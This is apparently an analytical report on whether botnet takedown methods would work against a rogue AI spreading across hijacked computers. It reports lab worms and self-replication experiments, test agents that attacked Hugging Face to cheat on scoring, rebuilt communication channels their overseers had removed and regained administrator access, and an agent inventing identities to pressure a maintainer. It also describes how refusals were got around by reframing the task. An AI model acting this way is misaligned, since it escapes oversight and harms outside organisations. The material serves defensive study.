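Private researchers have often been able to clean a botnet and decided against it. In 2008 Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini of the security company TippingPoint worked out how Kraken, a spam botnet of about 400,000 computers, chose its servers. They registered some of the names it would try, and in seven days their server received 1.8 million requests from bots. *Kraken Botnet Infiltration Triggers Ethics Debate* (Naraine, 2008) quotes Pierce as saying that one more click would have cut the bots off from their operators. TippingPoint left the computers alone, partly because it feared liability.

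Leder and his colleagues at the University of Bonn had similar control over Storm and could have told its bots to download a removal tool. They presented the method at a conference in December 2008 and published part of the code, but did not use the method to clean the network. The Conficker Working Group also discussed remote removal, but Dittrich quotes it as saying that it lacked the authority and resources.

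Companies that wanted to do more have usually gone to court. In February 2010 Microsoft obtained an order that took 277 domain names away from Waledac, another spam botnet, without warning its operators. In Dittrich's comparison of nine botnets, the four takedowns that combined court orders with technical measures all succeeded at the first attempt, while several that relied on only one of these failed. Nine cases are too few to prove much, and Dittrich counts the 2011 operation against Kelihos as a success although the botnet's operator later rebuilt it more than once.

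The legal basis for the most recent private operations is unclear. American agencies took part in the Sality takedown, but CrowdStrike has not publicly explained what legal authority it had for the Glassworm operation. It may have needed little, since Google and the hosting companies control their own services. Redirecting bots to one's own server also changes less on a victim's computer than running an uninstaller. But outsiders cannot judge whether CrowdStrike did more than this until they know how it closed the blockchain route.

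### Harm to people who were not the target

The best-known accident of this kind involved no change to anyone's computer. No-IP is a service that gives a permanent name to a home computer or camera whose numeric address keeps changing. Criminals used it to control malware, and in June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than twenty of No-IP's domains. Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through. But its servers failed to answer many requests for legitimate names, and people lost contact with their own websites, cameras and office machines. No-IP said about 1.8 million customers were affected. Microsoft blamed a technical error, gave the domains back within days and settled with No-IP in July.

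The judge had granted the order without hearing No-IP, which could have explained how many innocent customers shared those domains. Courts allow such secrecy because suspects who are warned can move their servers. Brewster reports in *The war on botnets* that Rove Digital, the Estonian company behind the DNSChanger malware, had earlier done this when it sensed that investigators were close. But No-IP was a legitimate business that criminals were abusing, and it had no obvious motive to warn them. Microsoft had made a related mistake in its 2011 case against Kelihos, when it sued the owner of another domain service. It later dropped the suit because criminals seemed only to have used the service.

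DNSChanger created a different problem, because its victims depended on the criminals' servers. The malware changed a computer's settings so that it looked up every website through Rove Digital's directory servers, which could send the user to fraudulent pages. If police had simply switched the servers off in November 2011, about four million computers would have lost the ability to find websites by name, and their owners would have thought the internet was broken.

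Instead, a court allowed the authorities to replace the criminals' servers with clean ones, which the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit organisation, ran for the FBI. The replacements were meant to run until March 2012, but the court extended this to July because so many computers still relied on them. More than 200,000 addresses were still using the servers when they closed. The clean servers spared victims a sudden failure, but they also removed the one symptom that would have made owners look for the malware.

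Reports of harm from the deletions themselves are scarce. Edgar, a critic of the warrants, writes that the American operations apparently had no negative consequences. This is fairly weak evidence that the deletions were safe, since an owner whose server failed in April 2021 might not have connected the failure with an FBI command. The lack of reports from the 24 Coreflood victims is stronger evidence, because they had agreed in advance and knew what to look for.

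### Is it right to clean a machine without consent?

The first argument for cleaning infected computers is that they harm other people. They send spam, attack websites and help to rob strangers, so the owner's wish to be left alone is not the only interest at stake. Pierce compared leaving the Kraken bots alone to watching a mugging and walking away. Cleaning usually benefits the owner too. Leder and colleagues thought many owners would be grateful, and pointed out that people already let antivirus software delete files without asking each time.

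Pierce's colleague David Endler disagreed, saying that nobody at TippingPoint could know what an infected machine was doing and that it might be keeping someone alive. Conficker did infect medical devices in hospitals, and some stopped working properly, but Leder and colleagues cite this case to argue that malware is much more likely to cause such harm than its removal is. They are probably right about the average computer, but neither they nor TippingPoint could say who would be responsible if removal broke an unusual one.

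Andrew Hay of the security company Q1 Labs objected on principle to sending any command to a machine without its user's knowledge and approval, even for the good of the internet. In the Coreflood takedown, the FBI had a court's backing, a working uninstall command and the help of about 25 of the largest American internet providers, as eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* reports. Yet in two months it obtained consent from only 24 victims. Seeking written consent can work for a hospital with an IT department, but it is hardly a way to clean hundreds of thousands of home computers before an operator reacts.

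Edgar accepts that governments should sometimes clean machines remotely but objects to the legal route. If a warrant lets the government delete code because it is an instrument of crime, he argues, a future rule could let it delete file-sharing programs or encryption software. The present rule offers some protection because its botnet provision applies only to computers that someone has damaged without authorisation. But judges hear only the government's side, and they decide whether there is probable cause to believe a crime occurred, which has little to do with whether an uninstaller is safe.

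Edgar proposes a law that would allow remote deletion only on hijacked devices, and only if it leaves their legitimate functions alone and agents copy no other data. Courts could consult independent technical experts, and the government would have to audit each operation and report its mistakes. Such a law would address Endler's worry better than a warrant does. Congress had not passed one when Edgar wrote in March 2024.

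Some measures stop short of deletion. The Coreflood stop command was temporary and owners could refuse it, and the Bredolab window let them decide whether to remove the malware. Leder and colleagues suggested that internet providers could include permission to filter botnet traffic in their contracts and let customers withdraw it. These measures give owners more control than deletion does, but they leave more malware running.

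### Would these powers cover an AI?

As of late 2026, no law or published official plan appears to deal specifically with deleting an AI system from third parties' computers. The closest AI laws apply to developers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Neither law permits anyone to remove a copy from someone else's computer.

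American authorities would therefore probably turn to Rule 41. If a rogue AI had copied its weights to hacked computers in five or more districts, the second and third conditions would be met, though the first is less certain. The hacking law punishes "whoever" knowingly sends harmful code and intentionally causes damage, which describes a thief who steals an AI model and releases it. But if the AI broke into the computers without any person intending it, investigators might have no human offender to name, and no court has decided whether an AI's own actions can count as a violation. A civil suit like the one against Coreflood would face a similar difficulty, because even unnamed defendants have to be people or organisations.

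The rule also would not cover copies on computers that the AI had rented or that owners had lent it, since nobody had damaged those machines. Agents could ask the hosting company or the owner to delete the files. They would need country-by-country agreements, like those used against PlugX, to remove copies abroad.

In the Exchange operation, agents copied each web shell as evidence before deleting it. This routine step would need rethinking for a rogue AI, because anyone who obtained a complete copy of its weights and had suitable hardware could run it again.

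## How would an AI running on hijacked machines differ from a botnet?

A bot carries out instructions that its operator wrote, whereas a rogue AI could write its own but would need much more powerful hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this situation, in which a language model chose and wrote the attacks for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

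### A worm that plans its own attacks

Ordinary worms, such as Conficker, contain a fixed set of attacks that patches can block. The experimental worm instead examined each machine, guessed at a weakness, tried an attack and changed its approach if the attack failed. It used an open-weight model, meaning that the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. The model fitted on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

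The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These imitated a company's Linux and Windows servers, its workstations and its smaller connected devices, such as cameras. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. (The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.)

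The worm gained administrator access in only 44% of its attempts, and most failures came from mistakes the model made in its attack code. It still took over most of the network because new copies kept attacking machines that earlier copies had failed to enter.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm received published advisories about them as reference material, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A patch still closes the flaw it was written for, but defenders cannot work from a fixed list of flaws against such a worm the way they could against Conficker.

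The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. In 2017, WannaCry, an ordinary worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and nobody was defending them. The researchers installed no antivirus software and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The 62% is therefore a poor guide to how far such a worm would get in a real company. The experiment did show that a fairly small model from 2025 could plan attacks on many different systems and spread without human help.

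### Why a few powerful machines could serve the rest

Only five of the 33 machines stood for computers with a GPU. On the others, the worm installed a copy that could run commands and attack neighbouring machines but had no model of its own. This copy sent prompts to a machine that had a model and acted on the responses.

This resembles a botnet, with the GPU machines in place of command servers, but the worm could capture more GPU machines. If one stopped responding, the copies that used it would switch to another. Copies also shared stolen passwords, so one copy could return to a machine after its owner had cleaned it. Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. That does not hold for every subset, because a worm that lost all its GPU machines could no longer plan.

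The main runs could not test this resilience. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for all 15 runs on one pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated network. Each copy sent its questions back through the chain of machines to the one where the worm had started, which passed them to the pool. Switching off that first machine would presumably have cut every copy off from the model.

The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up a model on a GPU machine it had captured. They gave it the administrator passwords, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Installing a copy without a model worked in 30 of 32. The difference came mostly from the extra software a model needs.

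In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could make complete copies of themselves. In their main demonstration, they gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights (learned numbers), on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, copied its weights there and started a new copy, which did the same to a machine in Finland. The copy in Finland then took over a machine in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention.

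Each of those copies could run without the others, so removing one would not have affected the rest. But the researchers had given every target an easy vulnerability and a GPU with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. In repeated laboratory tests, the same model produced a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task.

Models have quickly become better at this kind of task. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so Claude models could not copy themselves in the experiment and had to copy another model's weights instead. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. If this continues, the supply of suitable hardware may limit such an AI more than its ability to break into computers does.

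### What hardware does a copy need?

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. Developers often use 16 bits per parameter, but compressing the weights to 4 bits each usually keeps most of the model's ability. At 4 bits, 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 GB and 1 trillion take up 500 GB.

Sending 500 GB of weights takes about 67 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home, it takes more than two days.

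| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 8 minutes | 6.8 hours |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 2.3 days |

These times assume the connection runs at full speed throughout. A slow upload matters less if the weights are public. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the AI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, instead of sending them from the machine it was on. If the developer had kept the weights private and nobody had leaked them, the AI would have to send every new copy from an existing one or from a place where it had stored the file.

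The weights must also fit into memory, with room left for the text the model is working on. In the worm experiment, an 80 GB GPU could hold the model and about three requests at a time, and a 96 GB GPU could hold the model and about six. A 500 GB model would need at least seven 80 GB GPUs for its weights alone.

Most machines in the botnets that police have taken down would fall short of this:

- **Routers, cameras and TV boxes** usually have too little memory for even a 3.5 GB model. They could relay traffic, as NetNut's devices did.
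- **Ordinary PCs** could hold a 7-billion-parameter model and run it on the main processor. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read all the weights. If its memory delivers 50 GB per second, it can produce at most about 14 tokens per second.
- **Gaming PCs** with 16 or 24 GB of graphics memory could hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.
- **Servers with data-centre GPUs** could run the models from both experiments. A trillion-parameter model would need a server with about eight such GPUs, or several servers with a fast connection between them.

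Ordinary PCs could run a model, but probably not one that is good at spreading. In tests by Air and colleagues, a 35-billion-parameter model, five times the size that would suit an ordinary PC, produced no working copy in 25 runs. Its successor, of the same size, produced working copies in 4 of 31 runs, so this limit may not last. Gaming PCs are already a borderline case. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself on an 80 GB GPU, but compressing it to 4 bits to fit a gaming PC might make it less reliable.

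There are many suitable servers. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's financial reports and typical prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. But these GPUs are concentrated in cloud companies, research institutions and large firms, and are rare in homes. An AI that took over a network of home computers like 911 S5 would gain a huge number of relays but perhaps very few places to run a capable model.

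The AI could still use the weaker machines to hide where it was running, and it could store its weights on any PC with enough free disk space. A count of infected machines would therefore not show how many copies were running, and a machine with no running copy might still hold everything needed to start one.

### Could many weak machines share one model?

A language model processes text through a series of layers, so the layers can be split across several computers. Each computer runs its layers and sends the result to the next. A 500 GB model could in principle run on 100 home PCs, each holding 5 GB of it.

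The first problem is delay. If passing a result from one PC to the next takes 30 milliseconds, each token takes about three seconds to pass through all 100 PCs, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 minutes. The experimental worm needed hundreds of answers for each target. At 300 answers of that length, one target would take more than ten days. The PCs could work on many targets at once, because each PC can start another request as soon as it has passed on its result, but each attack would still be slow.

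The second problem is that people switch their computers off. If each PC is online 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 are online together only about 0.003% of the time. Storing each part on three PCs would make the whole model available about 90% of the time, but would require 300 PCs. In reality, PCs in the same time zone tend to go offline together at night, so the AI would need to spread the copies of each part around the world, which would make the delays longer.

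The 30 milliseconds and the 90% are assumptions, and an AI could improve on both by choosing its machines well. Four gaming PCs with 24 GB each could share a 61 GB model with only three transfers per token. Splitting a model works best inside a data centre, where the delay between servers is a tiny fraction of a millisecond. A large model split across home connections could probably run, but too slowly to react quickly to defenders.

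An AI could avoid the hardware problem by using a model that somebody else runs. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm that consists only of text. The worm spreads through messages between AI assistants installed on people's computers, and gets each assistant to copy the text into its configuration file. The attack worked in 63% of 2,250 trials on a test network and spread up to five hops. The worm needs no GPU on the victim's computer because the assistant already has access to a model. But it depends on that access, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it.

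### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real computers without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and then wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a server meant for installing software. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

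Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

No single agent was in charge. One calling itself PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments, but METR estimates that these were only about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Unlike Sality's bots, which passed along one operator's orders, the OpenAI agents wrote the orders themselves. Some interfered with one another's work.

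The attack did use something very like a botnet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. One agent wrote a script for these servers that fetched a file of commands from a public dataset every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. In effect, the servers were bots and the dataset was their command server. But the models that wrote the commands ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the agents acted through the hijacked servers without needing them to run.

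### How Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents

OpenAI had removed the agents' means of communication once before, without understanding what it was. Agents from earlier runs had been leaving notes for one another as files on the software server. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by 8 July agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages in the names of directories. They had also found a new route to the internet. Botnet operators often replace a lost channel, but in this case no person designed the replacement.

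The attack on Hugging Face weakened on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at almost the same time, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why the runs ended. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scoring, which may have made the remaining agents less likely to continue it.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws they had entered through, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials. This removed the agents from its systems, but Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it and could do nothing about the agents themselves.

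The agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left on the software server and used it to make themselves administrators again. Emotet returned in a similar way, through TrickBot infections that police had not removed.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July. Early the next day, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model and closely related models, and had secured their weights. Six days later, it found another version still running and shut that down too.

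The decisive step was ending the runs on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could do this because it owned or rented the machines, had records of what was running on them and could order its staff to act. Even with these advantages, OpenAI did not notice what the agents were doing until six days after Hugging Face had cut them off, and it took another ten days to find the last known version. If an AI were running on hijacked machines, nobody would have that authority over all of them.

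Other AI systems got out of their test environments in the same months. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems during tests. In another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In these cases, AI systems attacked outsiders without being specifically told to, but none was running on machines it had hijacked.

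### How AI shortens rebuilding

AI can also help the people who run ordinary botnets. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on about 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's conversations with Google's Gemini in March and April 2026. The criminal controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. When security software began to block their connections to the command server, he told the AI to study a short migration guide. Six minutes later, the AI had a new server running, after diagnosing and fixing two errors.

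Regaining the bots took longer. When the criminal came back from a break of about an hour and a half, no bots had connected. The AI eventually found that the service carrying the traffic was splitting it between the old and new servers, and asked him to switch the old one off. The bots reconnected 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction. The six-minute figure covers only the server, and recovering the botnet still required a person to act.

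Trend Micro concludes that takedowns lose much of their effect when criminals can rebuild this quickly. The files the AI needed totaled about 5 kilobytes, so other criminals could easily share them. But the criminal still controlled the old server and the route the bots used to reach it, so this was not a recovery from a takedown. If police had controlled that route, a new server would have had no bots, however quickly the AI built it. Emotet's operators needed ten months to return, and much of the difficulty was infecting computers again, which the AI in this case did not do by itself.

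The criminal did ask Gemini for a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, but Gemini refused. Gemini was also running on Google's servers, so Google could have ended Gemini's part in the operation by closing his account. With an open-weight model on his own hardware, he would not have depended on Google, and he might have found it easier to get the model to help. The company that reported the case sells security products, but it gives specific timings, and some of them, such as the long wait for the bots, weaken its headline claim.

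If the AI itself ran on the hijacked machines, it could combine this kind of repair with the spreading that Guan and colleagues demonstrated to replace both lost servers and lost machines. Nobody has tested how quickly it could do this while defenders removed its copies.

### What would give it away, and whom would it need?

A bot that is waiting for orders uses little of its computer's power, which helps to explain why Sality lasted for 23 years. A running copy of a capable model is easier to notice, because it occupies most of an expensive GPU's memory and uses a lot of electricity. Someone who rents the machine by the hour may see the cost. A file of 61 or 500 GB may also stand out when it arrives. But a busy data centre moves large files all the time, and an AI could run only when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Machines that only relayed the AI's traffic would be as hard to notice as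 ordinary bots.

The experimental worm left many other traces, including connections on unusual ports, new login keys and the same stolen passwords reused on many machines. Guan and colleagues warn that it left these traces partly because they chose not to let it hide. A worm with administrator access could delete logs or imitate normal traffic. But it would have to do so without mistakes on many different systems, and the model in the experiment made mistakes in most of its attacks.

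A botnet needs people to give orders, rent servers and repair what breaks. Once the experimental worm was running, it needed nobody for these tasks, and it ran on stolen computing power. But people had started it and had written its installation tools, after finding that the model often failed without them. Air and colleagues also told their models to break in and copy themselves, and one model refused in 77 of 124 runs. These experiments measure whether an AI can spread but not whether it would choose to. The Hugging Face agents did choose to attack a company unrelated to their task, but they were not trying to copy themselves onto its servers.

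The botnet column in the following table is based on takedown records. There is no documented case of such an AI in the wild, so the AI column is based on laboratory experiments, the hardware calculations and what agents did inside OpenAI.

| | Botnet | AI running itself on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Human operators send orders through servers or other bots | Any copy with access to a model can plan for itself, and copies can share work |
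| Adaptability | Changes when its developers write and deliver new code | Can write new attacks and replace lost channels, though the 2026 worm was slow and often failed |
| Hardware needs | Almost any connected device | An 80 GB GPU for the models in the experiments, possibly a gaming PC for some, and about eight such GPUs for a trillion parameters; weaker devices can relay traffic or store weights |
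| Visibility | Little activity between regular check-ins | Heavy GPU use and large file transfers where the model runs, but little activity on relays |
| Dependence on people | Needs operators to give orders, pay for servers and rebuild | People started it and built its tools in the experiments, but it then ran without them |

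## Which takedown methods would work against such an AI?

Experts disagree about whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread to hijacked machines. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes two of them from The Guardian. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and co-wrote the self-replication study by Air and colleagues, said that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, replied that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

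The written arguments are similarly divided. Air and colleagues argue that once an AI leaves the machines it started on and begins to replicate, defenders must disable every copy because there is no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise points out that strong AI systems run on many computers at once. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, accepts that fast, adaptive spread could outpace manual responses and that there may be no command server to seize. But he argues that the experiments so far have also revealed choke points. For example, the experimental worm needed vulnerable machines it could reach, working attacks or passwords, and hardware to plan on.

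METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at an earlier stage of the problem, assessing AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months, so this finding is a poor guide to models of late 2026.

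Nobody has tried a takedown against a rogue AI in the wild, so judgements about particular methods are mostly inferences from botnet records and the design of the experimental systems.

### Copies that take orders and copies that act alone

Most takedowns work because bots depend on remote commands, so cutting the command channel prevents most of the harm even if the malware stays on the machine.

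An AI could be organised in the same way, with a few machines running the model and thousands of others only carrying out its instructions. Those others would become idle if they lost contact with the model. But an AI could also put everything it needs on each machine. In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues produced, every new machine received the weights, the software that lets the model run commands, and the original instruction to break into the next server. Cutting the links between those copies would not have stopped any of them, because none depended on messages from the others.

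The worm built by Guan and colleagues combined the two designs, since only its copies on GPU machines were meant to plan for themselves. Suppose such a worm held 10,000 machines and 200 of them ran the model (both numbers are invented). If defenders cut every link between the machines, the 9,800 without the model would go idle. The other 200 would still have the goal and the ability to plan, and they could attack new targets unless someone had also disconnected them from the internet.

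Some botnets were partly independent too. Coreflood kept recording passwords when its servers did not answer, and the program that Sality installed can still replace wallet addresses. But these programs only do what their developers programmed them to do. An AI copy that lost contact could investigate why, look for other copies and set up a new channel, as the agents inside OpenAI did within days of losing their first.

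Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a "swarm" of modestly capable agents that replicate across cloud servers and consumer devices. He expects the swarm to be hard to eradicate because it would be widespread, keep copying itself and adapt to avoid removal. He distinguishes it from a single highly capable AI that has just escaped and has no backup copies yet. The single AI is more dangerous, but for a short time it depends on hardware that defenders can identify.

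### Seizing servers and sinkholing

Police could seize the command servers of Emotet and 911 S5 because many bots depended on a few machines. Fully independent copies of an AI would not have this weakness. A mixed design, in which weaker machines rely on GPU machines, would have it to some extent, but defenders would have to seize nearly all the GPU machines at about the same time because the weaker machines could switch between them.

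The data on a seized machine could still be valuable. Copies of the worm made by Guan and colleagues reserved targets through a coordination service, so that no two would attack the same machine, and posted stolen passwords to a shared store. Each new copy also received a list of the remaining targets. Investigators who captured this data could probably learn which machines the worm held, which it would attack next and which passwords to change. An AI could reduce this risk by giving each copy less information, but the copies would then attack some machines twice, miss passwords that others had found and have fewer GPU machines to fall back on.

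Sinkholing exploits a related weakness, since bots contact an address that defenders can take over. AI copies that share information must also contact something, and defenders who gained control of that address could record every copy that connected. If the copies were independent, though, the sinkhole would only locate them. A sinkhole replaces one destination and leaves the rest of the machine's internet connection alone, so a copy could connect to it and keep attacking other computers. Defenders would need to pass the list of machines quickly to someone able to disconnect or clean them. A sinkhole would not find copies that never communicated, but those copies would lose the advantages of working together.

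Cutting off contact can also do damage if the hostile code reacts to it. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm from November 2025 that spread through packages of ready-made code and needed no central command server. It compromised 796 packages with a combined total of more than 20 million downloads a week. If the worm could neither spread nor send out the data it had stolen, a fallback routine destroyed the files in the user's home directory. The evidence does not show how often this routine ran, but its existence means that defenders should find out what hostile code does in isolation before they isolate it. That would be harder with an AI, since a copy could decide at the time how to react, and researchers could not predict its decision from the code.

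### Ordering the copies to delete themselves

Emotet and Qakbot removed themselves, or shut down, because they accepted any file that passed a few fixed tests. An AI's copies might have an update channel with the same weakness. But a copy could examine a file before running it, compare it with what other copies had received, or remove its own code that accepts such files.

Some laboratory evidence supports the last possibility. Guan and colleagues did not tell their worm to improve its own code, yet it rewrote that code several times after an attack or a copy failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any safeguard running inside a machine the worm controlled, so they enforced containment from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines from outside them. An uninstaller has the same problem if it runs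 on the same machine as an AI with administrator access.

Language models read text and act on it, which gives defenders a kind of access they never had to Emotet. The AgentWorm experiment showed that a message can make an AI assistant adopt and pass on hostile instructions. Defenders could in principle leave instructions in a file or error message that a rogue AI would read, telling it to stop or to report where its other copies are. Nobody appears to have tested this against a self-replicating AI.

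A model's safety training might also help. Air and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model they tested never refused the task in 114 runs at the second link of the chain, but refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third. When a copy refuses to attack, its branch of the chain ends. Defenders might be able to provoke refusals, for example by making it obvious to the AI that it is breaking into a real company without permission. But the researchers also found the refusals inconsistent, and got around some of them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it further to remove its safety training. Provoking refusals therefore seems more promising against an AI that nobody has prepared for release than against one that a criminal has modified.

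Defenders can avoid the AI's own channels if they have another route to the machine. Google disabled apps containing NetNut's code through a security scanner that was already on the devices. Makers of operating systems and antivirus products could likewise send out a tool that finds and deletes a known weights file. An AI with administrator access could try to switch the scanner off first.

### Corrupting peer lists and imitating copies

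CrowdStrike was able to cut off Sality's operator because the bots accepted any machine that replied in the right format, and the operator had no practical way to change that format. An AI could require every copy to prove its identity with a secret key. If defenders found a flaw in the protocol, the AI could write a new version and send it out within minutes. Defenders would then have only one attempt, whereas CrowdStrike could repeat its attack every 40 minutes.

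Copies that cooperate still have to recognise one another, so each must carry something that proves its identity, such as a secret key. As with peer-to-peer botnets, defenders could let the AI infect a decoy computer and then take the key from that computer. If the AI runs on an open-weight model, defenders could also run the model themselves to help them imitate a copy in conversation. The AI could respond by giving each copy its own key and shutting out any copy that behaved oddly. But it might shut out some real copies, and it would have to notice an impostor before the impostor achieved its purpose.

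Copies of the experimental worm could recognize a sign that another copy had already taken a machine, and they skipped it. If owners could put the same sign on clean machines, the worm might leave those machines alone. A defender with access to the coordination service could similarly reserve targets and never attack them. Both ideas are extrapolations from the worm's published design, and Guan and colleagues tested neither. Unlike most takedown methods, they would let owners protect their own machines without anyone touching a stranger's computer. An AI that discovered the trick could stop checking for the sign, but it would then waste time on machines it already held.

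### A botnet that crashed because of a missing space

Hostile software can also break by accident. *Accidentally Crashing a Botnet* (Cashdollar, 2022) describes how a single typing error ended KmsdBot, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency and attacked websites. Researchers at the internet company Akamai were monitoring the botnet when it received an attack command that was missing the space between the target's name and the port number (which identifies a service on the target).

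The bot split each command at the spaces and looked for each value in its expected position. The missing space left the list one value short, and the bot crashed because it tried to read past the end without checking the length. It had no way to restart after a crash. Cashdollar concluded that the command had probably crashed every bot in contact with the server, and that the operators would have to infect the machines again to recover the botnet.

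The article is ambiguous about who sent the command. Its summary attributes the command to the botnet's own authors, but elsewhere Cashdollar writes that Akamai had made the botnet useless. Akamai clearly did reproduce the crash in its laboratory. Its researchers changed the server address in a copy of the malware so that it would contact their own machine, then sent it the same faulty command, and it crashed.

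The crash depended on every bot having the same fault and on none being able to restart. An AI's copies could well share faults, since they would run the same model with much the same software. The experimental worm's attack code was often faulty, and the worm had no feature for surviving a restart, so rebooting a machine would presumably have removed the copy on it, at least until another copy broke in.

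An AI would probably recover better than KmsdBot, provided that at least one copy had not received the faulty input. That copy could find the error, correct it and reinstall the copies that had crashed. Air and colleagues also observed that their models set up each new copy with slightly different folders, start-up scripts and settings, so an input that crashed one might not crash the next. To do lasting damage, defenders would need a fault common to nearly all the copies and a way to trigger it everywhere before the AI reacted. They should look for such faults but cannot plan on finding one in time.

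### Disconnecting machines

Whether it runs a rogue AI or ordinary botnet malware, every hijacked machine depends on a company for its internet connection, and a rented server also depends on one for its power and hardware. Disconnecting a machine does not require the AI to accept a file, trust a peer or contact a particular address, so it works on independent copies as well as on those that take orders.

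Cutting off hijacked machines should work best in large data centres. A cloud company controls the hypervisor beneath its customers' virtual machines and can stop any of them, whatever the AI has done inside it. Such companies own much of the hardware that can run a capable model, so a fairly small number of firms could probably reach a large share of the AI's copies. For a gaming PC at home, the internet provider would have to act. The "walled garden" used to quarantine devices infected with Mirai is an encouraging but small precedent.

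The main difficulty is finding the machines. O'Reilly argued that an AI would give itself away by sending 100 GB through a company's network every time it took over a new computer. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers are detectable, but they give four reasons why detection would still be hard:

- The models moved the weights, about 119 GB for the largest, by several different methods.
- They configured each copy differently, so there was no standard set of traces.
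- Organisations that work with AI move large models and start model servers all the time.
- Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time for a company to detect an intrusion was ten days, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

The comparison in the last point probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the ten days cover all kinds of intrusions, most of which involve no transfer that large. O'Reilly's argument is convincing for an ordinary office, where a 100 GB transfer to an accountant's PC would be strange, but it is weaker for a research cluster full of GPUs, which would be most useful to the AI.

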